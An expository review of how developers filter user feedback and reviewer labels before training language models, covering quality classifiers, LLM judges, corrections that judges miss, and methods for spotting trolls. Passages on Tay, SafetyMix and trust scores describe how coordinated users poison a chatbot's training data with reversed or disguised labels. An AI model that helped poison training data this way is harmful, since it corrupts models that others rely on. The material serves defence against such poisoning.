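Larger projects usually train a classifier to recognise quality. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of English and French models, trained a small classifier on 500,000 documents with machine-generated labels of low, medium or high quality. Of about 2,500 test documents labelled high, the classifier rated 77% high and 1% low.

Those results depend on labels that may themselves reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that reformatting a document to look like a Wikipedia article can get it past a filter that would otherwise reject it. Filters can also make the opposite error and reject good writing because of its subject. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a hand-picked test set for such failures, which includes well-written documents on taboo subjects.

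Accuracy can hide a useless filter. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) compares three Arabic quality classifiers, two of which had high accuracy on one test set but an F1 of 0. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision and recall here measure how well a classifier finds good documents, and neither classifier correctly identified any. If most documents are bad, a classifier that rejects everything will usually be right.

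The forum correction is short, rude and nothing like an encyclopedia article, so this kind of filter would probably discard it. It would discard "Wrong date, it was 1987" too. A developer could use good past corrections as the reference text instead, but the filter would then favour people who write like earlier contributors.

### LLM judges

An *LLM judge* is a large language model that receives an item, usually with the conversation around it and a written policy, and returns a verdict. A developer can change its rules by rewriting a sentence of the policy. For the forum correction, the policy could include instructions to remove hateful claims, keep items that quote such a claim to criticise it, and ignore rudeness towards the chatbot. A judge that applied this policy properly would keep the correction. Without the last two instructions, the judge might keep or remove it.

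In October 2025 OpenAI published two models for this job, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them where the subject is nuanced, labelled examples are scarce and speed matters less than explained decisions. On a test that applied several policies at once, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller. An answer counted as right only if it matched the correct label under every policy, so these figures understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. With five policies, for example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each, independently, would score 47%.

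Both models had an F1 of 82.9% on the public test set that Markov and colleagues released. Ovalle and colleagues later ran the larger model on the same set with their own company's policy, and its F1 was 61.9%. Other settings may have differed, but the test's labels follow OpenAI's definitions, so a judge that correctly applied another company's policy would still be marked wrong where the two differ. A judge's score therefore partly measures how well its policy matches the test's labels.

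*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) shows that accuracy varies with the policy. The model's F1 ranged from 0.72 under a policy for a game scenario to 1.00 under one for language learning. Having the model reason before answering raised the game score to 0.83 but lowered the score for a film scenario from 0.86 to 0.73.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested AI judges on posts from the social network Bluesky, including 1,000 chosen at random, of which 2.7% were harmful. Given the full policy, the best judge, Gemini 3.5, caught 67% of the harmful posts in this random sample (its recall), and 55% of the posts it flagged were harmful (its precision). Because harmful posts were so rare, wrongly flagging about 1.5% of the harmless ones was enough to make nearly half of its flags mistakes. Bluesky's own system removed no harmless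 posts in the sample but caught only 12% of the harmful ones. These recall figures are rough because the sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts.

When the judges had only short definitions of each category, they flagged far too much. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags, but judges could still apply the same rules differently. Gemma 4 often labelled a post rude where Qwen 3.5 labelled it safe. When asked to justify these decisions, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. They could easily disagree about "You idiot" in the same way. Human review did little to settle such cases, because two of the researchers who independently decided which model had made the better decision had low agreement (kappa = 0.27).

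Judges cost more than classifiers but much less than people. Labelling all 4,000 posts in the benchmark with Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49, or about $12,000 per million posts. Many posts had images, so short text items should cost less, though long conversations might not. Three human reviewers per item would cost $1 million in the earlier example. Gemma 4, which a developer can run on its own machines, handled about 49 posts a minute, so a million would take about two weeks on that set-up.

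Judges are also hard to tune. A developer can turn a judge's verdict into a score by using the probability the model assigned to "harmful", but this probability tends to be close to 0 or 1 for models that reason first. Few items lie in between, so raising the threshold to avoid a few false removals can also let through many harmful items. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to flag 10% of harmless requests, it caught 87.3% of harmful ones, almost as many as Iris. At a limit of 5%, it caught 46.6%, while Iris caught 78.6%. DeepSeek also used about five times as much computing per item as Iris.

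That comparison somewhat favours Iris, because its developers built the test around their own policy. On four public sets of requests with their original labels, Iris had an average F1 of 81.6%, slightly below the 81.9% of a small safety model called Shieldstral. Still, OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a slower judge should assess.

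A filter that works on one kind of text may not work on another. Shieldstral, designed for checking chats, flagged 34% of the random Bluesky posts when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy. Developers likewise can't assume that a judge tested on posts will work on feedback.

### Corrections that a judge cannot recognise

After removing harmful text, the developer must still decide whether each correction is right. Of the four designs, only an LLM judge can seriously attempt this, and it may do worst on the corrections that matter most.

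Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, started with 500 hard questions, mainly about code and mathematics, and good answers to them. They had the model Gemini 3 Flash corrupt each answer in four ways: swapping cause and effect, deleting a crucial detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a piece of logic. One deletion turned a database command that removes inactive accounts into one that removes every account. The model also wrote a short, casual complaint, like one a user might send, explaining how to fix the error.

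Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised the 2,000 corrupted answers twice, once with the complaints and once without them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the error. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 complaints from real chats, after using a model to exclude complaints about personal taste, such as one from a user who wanted a pasta recipe to be vegan.

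Gemini 3.1 Pro also chose the better of the two revisions of each answer, this time without seeing the complaint. It could reasonably prefer the unaided revision if both had fixed the error, so the last column of the table covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the error and the unaided one did not.

| Answers and model revising them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer when only feedback had fixed it |
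|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% of 205 |
| Corrupted, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% of 574 |
| Real chats, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% of 215 |
| Real chats, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% of 274 |

(For Qwen3-8B on corrupted answers, the paper's text gives 43% and 78% fixed, but the averages in its tables are the ones shown here.)

Feedback helped both models in both settings. But in the real chats where only feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose the fixed answer 34% to 54% of the time. For Gemini's revisions, it chose the unfixed answer in 63% of cases.

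Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model judges poorly on the same questions where it struggles to correct errors. To test this, they had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions, one made with feedback and one without, in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the error. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix the corrupted answer by itself, and 72% of the time where it had needed feedback.

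Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone and formatting, and the judge also appeared to reward this polish. When it compared an original answer with a corrupted version that differed in little except the error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time, but it often missed errors when the answers also differed in other ways.

This is a problem for any developer who keeps a correction only if a judge prefers the answer it leads to. A model gains most from feedback on errors it can't find itself. A judge of similar ability will often miss the same errors, so it may see no improvement and discard the correction. The corrections that pass will tend to be ones the model could have worked out itself. A much stronger judge reduces the problem, as the 81% for Qwen's corrupted answers suggests, but the developer of a leading model may not have one.

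The real-chat figures are less reliable than they look, because the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem agreed only weakly with human ones. Kappa was 0.24 on a sample of 63 real chats, compared with 0.81 on a sample of 94 corrupted answers. Some answers counted as fixed may still have had the problem, so the judge may have been right to reject them. The 55% for Gemini's corrupted answers is better evidence, but it is still a poor result for a judge.

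Unlike the judge in this experiment, a judge filtering feedback would normally see the user's complaint. That should help it find the disputed detail, though it would still have to decide whether the user was right. The study did not use the judge's choices to filter training data, so the effect on a trained model is still a prediction.

### Turning complaints into rules

A filter can also rewrite feedback before deciding how to use it. Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, describe a system called UNO that does this with an LLM:

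1. The LLM reads a user's question, the first answer and the user's later messages. It ignores small talk and new questions, and turns any complaints into instructions. If a user says that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical and ignores its social impact, the instructions are to use accessible language and emphasise real-world impact. Conversations that yield no instructions are discarded.
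2. The LLM revises the first answer to follow the instructions. The revision becomes the preferred answer in a training pair and the original becomes the rejected one.
3. Software groups conversations with similar questions and instructions.
4. For each question, the LLM predicts what instructions a good answer should follow, without seeing the user's complaint. A second model measures how far these are from the instructions drawn from the complaint. Wang and colleagues call this distance the *cognitive gap*.
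5. If a group's average gap is small, UNO trains an add-on to the model directly on the pairs, and keeps it only if its answers beat the original model's often enough. If the gap is large or the add-on fails, UNO instead trains a critic that suggests improvements to the model's draft answers.

From the forum correction, the LLM might extract the instruction "Describe the claim that all immigrants are criminals as hate speech," which leaves out the insult and keeps the useful part. But the first step checks only whether a complaint is relevant and specific, so a complaint from a user who is confidently wrong produces an equally clear instruction.

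Wang and colleagues argue that when a complaint is far from anything the model would have predicted, the model can't tell whether it contains hard knowledge that the model lacks or is just noise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge had much the same difficulty. UNO handles this by using such complaints more cautiously instead of throwing them away.

In tests with simulated users, UNO worked better than training on everything that passed the LLM's first filter. On tasks with short questions and long answers, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4 before training, 70.4 after training directly on all the preference pairs and 77.1 with UNO. UNO also beat the alternatives on real chats, as scored by another model. Its answers take 1.5 to 1.8 times as long on average, because it drafts, criticises and revises them.

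Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the cognitive gap did not affect the final quality, because the later comparison with the original model caught the groups on which training had failed. Using the gap mainly avoided training on those groups. Each set of tasks had only two to four groups, too few to show that a large gap reliably indicates bad feedback.

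## Can a filter tell malicious contributors from honest ones?

Most of the filters described so far don't use information about who sent an item, so they can miss people who set out to teach a model something bad. Microsoft ran into this problem with Tay, a chatbot for 18- to 24-year-olds that it launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay was soon posting racist messages and denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours. The BBC's *Tay* reports that the company blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people". According to PCWorld, Microsoft didn't say how the attack worked. Many people believed that Tay both repeated phrases on request and learned them, but it is unclear how much of the abuse Tay had learned rather than just repeated.

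### Simulated helpers and trolls

Meta ran the same risk when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public in 2022. Its researchers built a test called SafetyMix to find out whether software could identify trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes simulated users who each submit about ten messages and label each one safe or unsafe. The messages come from an earlier project that recorded the correct labels. Half the users are helpers, who always label correctly. The other half are trolls. Ordinary trolls reverse 80% of their labels, which makes about 40% of all labels wrong.

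The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 others with correct labels. They averaged its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would give 50%.

A developer who has no correct labels to check against can use *cross-validation* to check users' labels against one another. The developer trains a classifier on some of the labelled messages, has it predict the labels of the rest, and treats any label that disagrees with the prediction as suspect. This works when most labels are right, because the classifier then learns mostly correct patterns. OpenAI's team used a two-part version to find labelling mistakes in its moderation data.

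One filter removes only the messages with suspect labels. Another removes everything from users with too many suspect labels. A third removes everything from the worst users, then the suspect messages from everyone else. The table gives the final classifier's error rates, including those for a combined trust score explained below.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half trolls who send only disguised abuse |
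|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| By message | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| By user | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| By user and message | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined trust score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, filtering by user and message cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, not far from the 8% that perfect removal would give. Removing all of a user's messages did worse than removing individual messages, probably because even these trolls label a fifth of their messages correctly, and discarding correct labels does more harm when there are only 200 messages.

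The best filter found 83% of the bad troll examples, but they made up only 54% of what it removed. The classifier still improved a great deal, so losing many good examples did less harm here than keeping the bad ones. When there were no trolls, most of the filters raised the error rate by a point or two because they removed some of the helpers' messages by mistake.

The last kind of troll in the table sends only abuse that contains no obvious bad words, and marks all of it safe. Every filter in the table raised the error rate, which was 21% with no filter and between 28% and 38% with the user-based methods.

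Ju and colleagues think part of the reason is that the data contained no disguised abuse with a correct label, since the helpers sent only plain messages. A classifier trained on this data learns that disguised abuse is safe, so its predictions agree with the trolls' labels. Its predictions may also count against helpers who correctly mark plain abuse as unsafe. The results of filtering by message fit this explanation, because that method found only 12% of the bad examples and 71% of what it removed was sound. But the explanation doesn't fit the results of filtering by user, which removed only troll messages and found 63% of them, yet had the highest error rate of all. The paper doesn't explain this.

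### Combining a message with its sender's record

Removing a whole user is drastic, and judging a message alone ignores useful evidence. The combined score is a compromise. A message's *trust* is the probability that the cross-validation classifier gives to the label the user chose. If it thinks a message is 80% likely to be unsafe and the user marked it safe, the trust is 0.2. The filter then computes

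score = α × (trust of this message) + (1 − α) × (average trust of the same user's other messages)

and removes messages that score too low. The developer chooses α, which sets how much the message itself counts.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a message has a trust of 0.6. If the sender's other messages average 0.2, the score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. If they average 0.9, the score is 0.75. A filter that removes everything below 0.5 would drop the message in the first case and keep it in the second, although the message and its label are the same.

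(The paper says that setting α to 0 gives filtering by message. In its printed formula, α = 0 ignores the message and counts only the user's record, and α = 1 gives filtering by message. A companion report, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describes the score as the message's trust plus α times the sum of the others, which would fit the remark.)

A filter that scores contributors needs a record of who sent what. Anthropic separates business customers' feedback from user and customer IDs before using it, so a filter would have to score those users before that step or do without their history.

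### What happened with real users

Paid reviewers judged 31% of the human messages in a sample of BlenderBot 3 conversations to be of poor quality. They judged 42% of those, or about 13% of all the human messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. The other poor-quality messages were off topic, nonsensical or poor in some other way, as ordinary chat often is.

Ju and colleagues tested their combined score on 527 messages from 81 of these conversations. It picked out the poor messages more accurately than scoring each message alone, so poor messages tend to come from the same people. But users had not labelled these messages, and the trust scores came from a ready-made safety classifier, so the test doesn't show that the method can find false ratings.

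A later paper on the same chatbot, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, comes closer. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to predict whether an answer was good. They then removed all ratings from users who disagreed too often with cross-validation predictions, and retrained it. Accuracy rose from 80.7% to 82.0%. A model trained on only 22,928 labels from paid reviewers reached 88.8%, and adding the filtered user ratings raised that to 89.2%. Paid reviewers also labelled the test answers, which favours the model trained on their labels. Even so, filtering by user removed only about 7% of the model's errors here, compared with about a quarter in SafetyMix (from 31% to 23%).

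The most likely reason is that far fewer than 40% of the real ratings were false. Even unpleasant users often gave sincere feedback. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and they paid reviewers to check the users' ratings. Complaints were about equally reliable in adversarial and ordinary conversations. When users marked an answer off topic, reviewers called it good 36% of the time in adversarial conversations and 39% in ordinary ones. Praise was somewhat less reliable in adversarial conversations, where reviewers approved of 81% of the answers users had liked and 77% of those they had not rated, a gap of 4 points. In ordinary conversations the figures were 92% and 85%, a gap of 7 points. A developer who discarded all feedback from adversarial conversations would lose many valid complaints.

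### When trolls outnumber helpers

Cross-validation fails if most labels are wrong, because the classifier then learns the trolls' pattern and flags the helpers as suspect. Ilagan (2023), in *Learning to love diligent trolls*, proposes a method that can still work in this case, but it requires several users to label the same messages.

Suppose Ana and Ben mark messages 1, 2 and 3 unsafe and messages 4 and 5 safe, while Cal does the reverse. A majority vote would accept Ana and Ben's labels. *Latent class analysis* groups messages that received the same pattern of labels, which here puts messages 1 to 3 in one group and 4 and 5 in another. The labels alone don't show which group is safe. Ilagan assumes it is the larger one, because a decent chatbot produces more safe messages than unsafe ones. On that assumption, Cal is right and Ana and Ben are trolls. Since they are reliably wrong, the developer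 can reverse their labels and use them.

Real labels are messier, so the software estimates how often each user marks messages in each group as safe. It uses these estimates to assign the messages to groups, uses the new groups to update the estimates, and repeats both steps until the results barely change.

In simulations with 50 users, 200 messages and five labels per message, the method worked very well when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, because consistently reversed labels still contain information about the correct ones. It always beat a majority vote. When the trolls chose most of their labels at random, those labels contained no such information, and the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote.

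The method is hard to apply to chatbot feedback because users rate their own conversations, and having five strangers label each one would raise privacy problems. The analysis also needs at least twice as many messages as users, and it can't use anyone who gives every message the same label. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' filter.

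Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid the need for shared items. Their system learns a score for each answer (in their tests, a simulated robot's movements) together with a trust value *t* for each rater. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

σ(*t* × (score of A − score of B)),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A positive *t* means the rater tends to prefer the higher-scoring option, a value near 0 means the ratings look random, and a negative one means the rater tends to prefer the lower-scoring option. The system ignores raters with values near 0 and in effect reverses those with negative ones.

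Reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same, so the data fit "three honest raters and a troll" exactly as well as "three trolls and an honest rater". The system starts with all scores at zero and trusts everyone equally, so its first steps follow the majority. It found the right answer in all 200 simulated runs with three reliable raters and one who opposed them, but never with one reliable rater and three opponents.

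Ilagan's method avoids this problem because it adds the fact that most messages are safe, which doesn't come from the labels. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits*, argue that such outside information is always necessary. If two people call an answer good and eight call it bad, the eight may be honest and the two lying, or the reverse, and no statistic computed from the ratings can show which. The same ambiguity can arise on a single subject even if most ratings are sound overall, because someone may rate arithmetic honestly and politics dishonestly.

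One solution is to check a small random share of items against the truth and learn which raters to trust on which subjects. In simulations, this recovered the right answers with 80% of the raters working against it. However, the checks have to include items on the disputed subject. If that subject makes up 1% of feedback and the developer checks 1% of items at random, only one item in 10,000 is a check on that subject, so it would take fewer checks to target the subject directly. Checking also requires a correct answer, which may not exist if the dispute is about whether a joke is offensive.

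### Honest people who disagree

A trust score measures how often a user disagrees with a classifier, and people disagree for many reasons. The user whose past messages averaged 0.2 could be a troll, but could also be someone who writes in a dialect that the classifier misclassifies as abuse, and who correctly marks those messages safe. When that person labels a message on another subject with a trust of 0.6, the combined score is 0.40 and the filter removes the label. Filtering by message alone would have removed only the disputed labels, while adding the user's history can also remove their labels on other subjects.

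This follows from the formula but is still an inference about real feedback. SafetyMix could not test it because every simulated helper gave the correct label, so none disagreed in good faith. Xu and colleagues did not report whose ratings their filter removed.

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect among paid reviewers in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers, people who answered carelessly or dishonestly. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated the same 350 items for safety were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowdworkers who answered 16 questions about their work were spammers. The researchers ranked everyone with three common measures of reliability, such as average agreement with the others, and removed people starting with the lowest ranked.

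The measures often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the safety data, two of them did best when they removed the lowest 2–4% of people. On the survey, no measure was more accurate than assuming nobody was a spammer. Once removals passed about 5%, the average answer drifted away from the honest participants' average, and the range of opinion usually narrowed.

Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. Someone who always picks the most common answer will often agree with the majority, so they can score higher on a measure of agreement than a careful person with an unusual view.

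This is good evidence that dissent and bad faith are easy to confuse, but it comes from only two datasets, and someone had to judge who the "known" spammers were. Paid spammers also differ from trolls in that they want to finish quickly rather than change the model. The measures compared people with one another, whereas Ju and colleagues' filter compares them with a classifier. But that classifier learns from the majority's labels, so the same confusion seems likely.

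Some public rating sites limit the damage by removing very few people. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people vote on computer-generated 3D objects, and reports that 31 of its 8,096 accounts were flagged. The site flags a user only if the probability of their votes being that far from the consensus by chance is less than 1 in 100,000. At that threshold, chance should flag less than one account, so nearly all 31 really did vote differently from the consensus. They may have been cheating or had unusual taste.

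Strict thresholds also miss many bad contributors. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes a site where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, tested a similar method on 25 users who had sent repetitive or meaningless messages and 25 normal users. The method flagged 13 of the users who had sent such messages and one normal user. Many of the 12 it missed behaved normally some of the time.

Short histories make these errors more likely. Suppose an honest user disagrees with the classifier on 20% of items, and a filter removes anyone who disagrees on more than half. This user has about a 10% chance of removal after three ratings, but only 0.6% after ten. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) reports this problem in a public dataset of people's preferences between answers, where the lowest reliability scores belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few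 items. Limiting how often each account can vote, as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) suggests, forces an attacker to open more accounts, but it also leaves the filter with a shorter history for each account.

Reducing a user's influence gradually is gentler than removing the user. *RE-PO* (2025) describes a method that estimates how likely each label is to be right and how reliable each person is, then gives doubtful labels less weight in training. This fits Ghafouri and colleagues' finding that reviewers' inconsistency varied smoothly, with no gap between good and bad reviewers. But low weights can still suppress a minority's views if they are based on the same comparison with the majority. Reversing labels is even riskier. Hosseini and colleagues warn that it could override valid preferences where people want different things. The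 model would then learn the opposite of what the dissenters asked for.

A more promising approach is to compare people with others like them, since groups can differ systematically in what they find harmful. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that estimates a separate correct label for each group and counts a label as noise only if it departs from the person's own group. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of each person's reliability had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct label for everyone.

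Small groups need many more labels per item. With five labels per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the true labels of a group that made up 30% of reviewers. For a group of 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach 92%. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better than the alternatives did, but showed no significant advantage on offensiveness.

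To use NUTMEG, a developer also has to know which group each person belongs to. The developer can ask paid reviewers, but would have to collect sensitive information from users or guess their group from their behaviour. A troll could also claim to belong to any group. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using other evidence too, such as how long someone spends on a task and how they answer test questions with clear solutions. A person with unusual opinions can pass those tests as easily as anyone else.

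## Does it matter who the reviewers are?

Comparing people with others in their group makes sense only if groups differ in what they find harmful. Groups do differ, but people within a group differ from one another far more. A reviewer's background therefore poorly predicts how they will judge a text, though it can still change what a small panel removes.

### Ingroup and outgroup labels

An *ingroup reviewer* belongs to the group that a text is about, and an *outgroup reviewer* does not. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared how the two kinds of reviewer judged 6,822 short posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Three ingroup and three outgroup reviewers rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it was to the group. The 828 reviewers, all in the US, made about 40,000 judgements.

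Ingroup and outgroup reviewers disagreed about whether a post was toxic in 27.5% of cases. Usually the outgroup reviewers saw harm where the ingroup reviewers did not, most clearly in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. In posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, each group was about equally likely to be the one that saw harm. In posts about Asian people, the ingroup reviewers more often saw harm where the outgroup reviewers did not.

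Some of that 27.5% is due to chance, because panels of three are small. If a quarter of all people find a post toxic, whatever their background, two random panels of three will reach different majority verdicts on it 26% of the time. Chance wouldn't push the disagreements in one direction, so outgroup reviewers' tendency to see more harm is better evidence of a real difference than the 27.5%.

The tilt may come from having to guess what hurts someone else. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. People consistently expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. Outgroup reviewers might overestimate harm in the same way. However, this wouldn't explain the result for Asian people, and a finding about images may not apply to text.

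Saying that outgroup reviewers overestimate harm assumes that ingroup reviewers are right. Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating ingroup labels as the gold standard, which is reasonable if the question is whether a post hurts a group, since its members should know. But this is still a value choice, and measurement can't settle it. A developer might prefer to remove whatever offends most users, or whatever offends any sizeable group.

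It isn't always clear which group should decide, either. One post in the dataset tells women not to wear a hijab, calling it a symbol of oppression. The researchers classed the post as being about Muslims, and two-thirds of their Muslim ingroup reviewers were men.

The posts were also written by machines rather than by social media users. There are 2,520 statements from Toxigen, a collection of generated text about minorities, and 4,302 items that put the same statements in a conversation written by GPT-4o. Adding a conversation reduced disagreement on posts about Asian and Black people and increased it for the other six groups. Feedback usually comes with a conversation too, so a developer shouldn't expect the 27.5% to hold for its own data.

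Existing filters did poorly when judged against the ingroup labels. Averaged over the eight groups, OpenAI's moderation tool was right 63.6% of the time, Perspective API 58.6% and the safety model Llama Guard 68.7%. About 40% of the posts are toxic, so a filter that kept everything would be right about 60% of the time. The filters may have struggled because Toxigen's hate speech is often implicit. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that developers may have relied too much on outgroup labels. That doesn't fit the results well, because outgroup reviewers usually saw more harm than the ingroup did, while these filters missed much of it.

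The researchers also trained the same small model on three sets of labels and tested each version against ingroup labels. Accuracy was 75.2% after training on ingroup labels, 74.9% after training on a majority vote of both sides, and 72.3% after training on outgroup labels. The test had 669 posts, so the first two results differ by two posts. Including ingroup reviewers seems to help, but excluding everyone else barely improved accuracy.

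### How much of a judgement comes from the group?

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, looked at group differences in three datasets where more people had judged each text:

- DICES contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, which makes it the closest of the three to user feedback. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, describe a part of it in which 104 US reviewers, recruited for a balance of race, age and gender, each judged the same 350 conversations.
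- POPQUORN includes 1,500 Reddit comments that 262 people rated for offensiveness, with about nine ratings per comment. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, recruited a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race.
- D3CODE contains online comments that people in 21 countries rated, so it also picks up differences between countries.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues split each judgement into three parts:

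judgement = baseline + group shift + individual remainder

The judgement is 1 if the reviewer finds the text offensive and 0 if not. The baseline is the share of a broad pool of people who would find it offensive. The group shift is how much higher or lower that share is among people with the reviewer's background. The remainder is the judgement minus the baseline and the group shift, and it averages zero across people with the same background.

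Suppose 30% of the general pool and 45% of one group find a text offensive. If "offensive" is scored as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, a group member's rating is the pool average (0.30), plus the group's difference from the pool (0.15), plus the member's difference from the group average. That last difference is 0.55 for a member who finds the text offensive and −0.45 for one who doesn't, so its size is at least three times the group's difference from the pool.

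Real differences between groups were also small. A single trait, such as race, age or gender, explained at most 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text in the D3CODE dataset, 2.6% in POPQUORN and 1.7% in DICES. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

A sizeable gap between groups can produce figures as small as these. If half the reviewers in the example came from the group and half from the general pool, the 15-point gap would explain only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements. Two people from the same half would agree about 54% of the time, and two from different halves about 52%. Most of the variation comes from people with the same background giving different answers.

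This is also why knowing a reviewer's group helps so little in predicting their judgement. In the example, the best guess for any one reviewer is "not offensive", whichever group they belong to. Wang, Zhang and colleagues gave nine language models the demographic details of individual reviewers and asked them to predict each reviewer's judgements. Accuracy stayed at about 59%, the same as without the details. But averaging the predictions for all of a text's reviewers gave a better estimate of their average judgement, raising the correlation with the real averages from 0.43 to between 0.53 and 0.54.

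Averaging helps because individual remainders tend to cancel out. If each person's remainder has variance σ², the sum of *n* independent remainders has variance *n*σ². The average is that sum divided by *n*, so its variance is *n*σ²/*n*², or σ²/*n*. Averaging doesn't shrink the group shift, because everyone in the group shares it.

### What a panel of three can show

In the example, three reviewers from the general pool would vote to remove the text with probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216, while three reviewers from the group would do so with probability of about 0.425. Over 1,000 texts like this one, the group's panels would remove about 209 more than the general panels. The choice of panel therefore matters a great deal, even though group membership explains little of the variation.

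Suvarna and colleagues found the opposite pattern for posts about women: outgroup reviewers saw more harm. If the 45% figure applied to outsiders and the 30% figure to group members, outsiders would remove about twice as many texts.

Three judgements from each side can't reliably show the gap on a single text. About half the time (51%), the group's three reviewers would cast no more votes for removal than three from the general pool. Adding reviewers improves reliability slowly, because the *standard error*, the typical distance between a sample's result and the true value, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a share *p* among *n* reviewers.

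| Reviewers on each side | Standard error, general pool (true share 30%) | Standard error, group (true share 45%) | Standard error of the gap (true gap 15 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 points | 29 points | 39 points |
| 30 | 8 points | 9 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 5 points | 5 points | 7 points |

With 30 reviewers on each side, the gap is barely larger than its standard error. With 100, it is about twice its standard error. A study would need about 160 reviewers on each side to detect the gap four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

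With more reviewers, a developer can measure the gap more accurately but still has to decide what to do about it. Both shares are below half, so a large panel from either side will usually keep the text by majority vote. A panel of 101 group members would vote to remove it only about 16% of the time. A developer who thinks that offending 45% of a group is reason enough to remove a text needs a different rule, such as removing anything that at least 40% of the group finds offensive.

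### Many ratings from few people

A developer can also measure the average gap over many texts, which takes fewer judgements of each text. But the result then depends on how many people take part as well as how many ratings they give.

In POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens found that Black reviewers rated the same comments 0.18 points higher than Asian reviewers on a five-point offensiveness scale, with a standard error of about 0.045. This difference and several differences by age were highly significant. The analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some reviewers being stricter than others. Each person rated about 50 comments, so the analysis treated one unusually strict reviewer's ratings as about 50 independent pieces of evidence.

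In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis, allowing for each reviewer's general strictness. The estimated gap between Black and Asian reviewers barely changed, at 0.19 points, but its standard error rose to 0.16. None of the differences by race, age, gender or education remained statistically significant. With so few reviewers, the true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly negative to half a point, so the data don't rule out a substantial difference.

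The same problem may affect ModelCitizens. Its reviewers made an average of about 48 judgements each, but the significance test Suvarna and colleagues used treats ratings as independent, so the reported differences may be less certain than they look.

### Background matters more for some texts

Maurer and colleagues also looked for traits that matter only for certain kinds of text. In POPQUORN, no trait had a lasting effect by itself, but hateful words raised older reviewers' ratings more than younger ones'. In D3CODE, women appeared to give higher toxicity ratings to texts with words related to prostitution, many of which are slurs against women.

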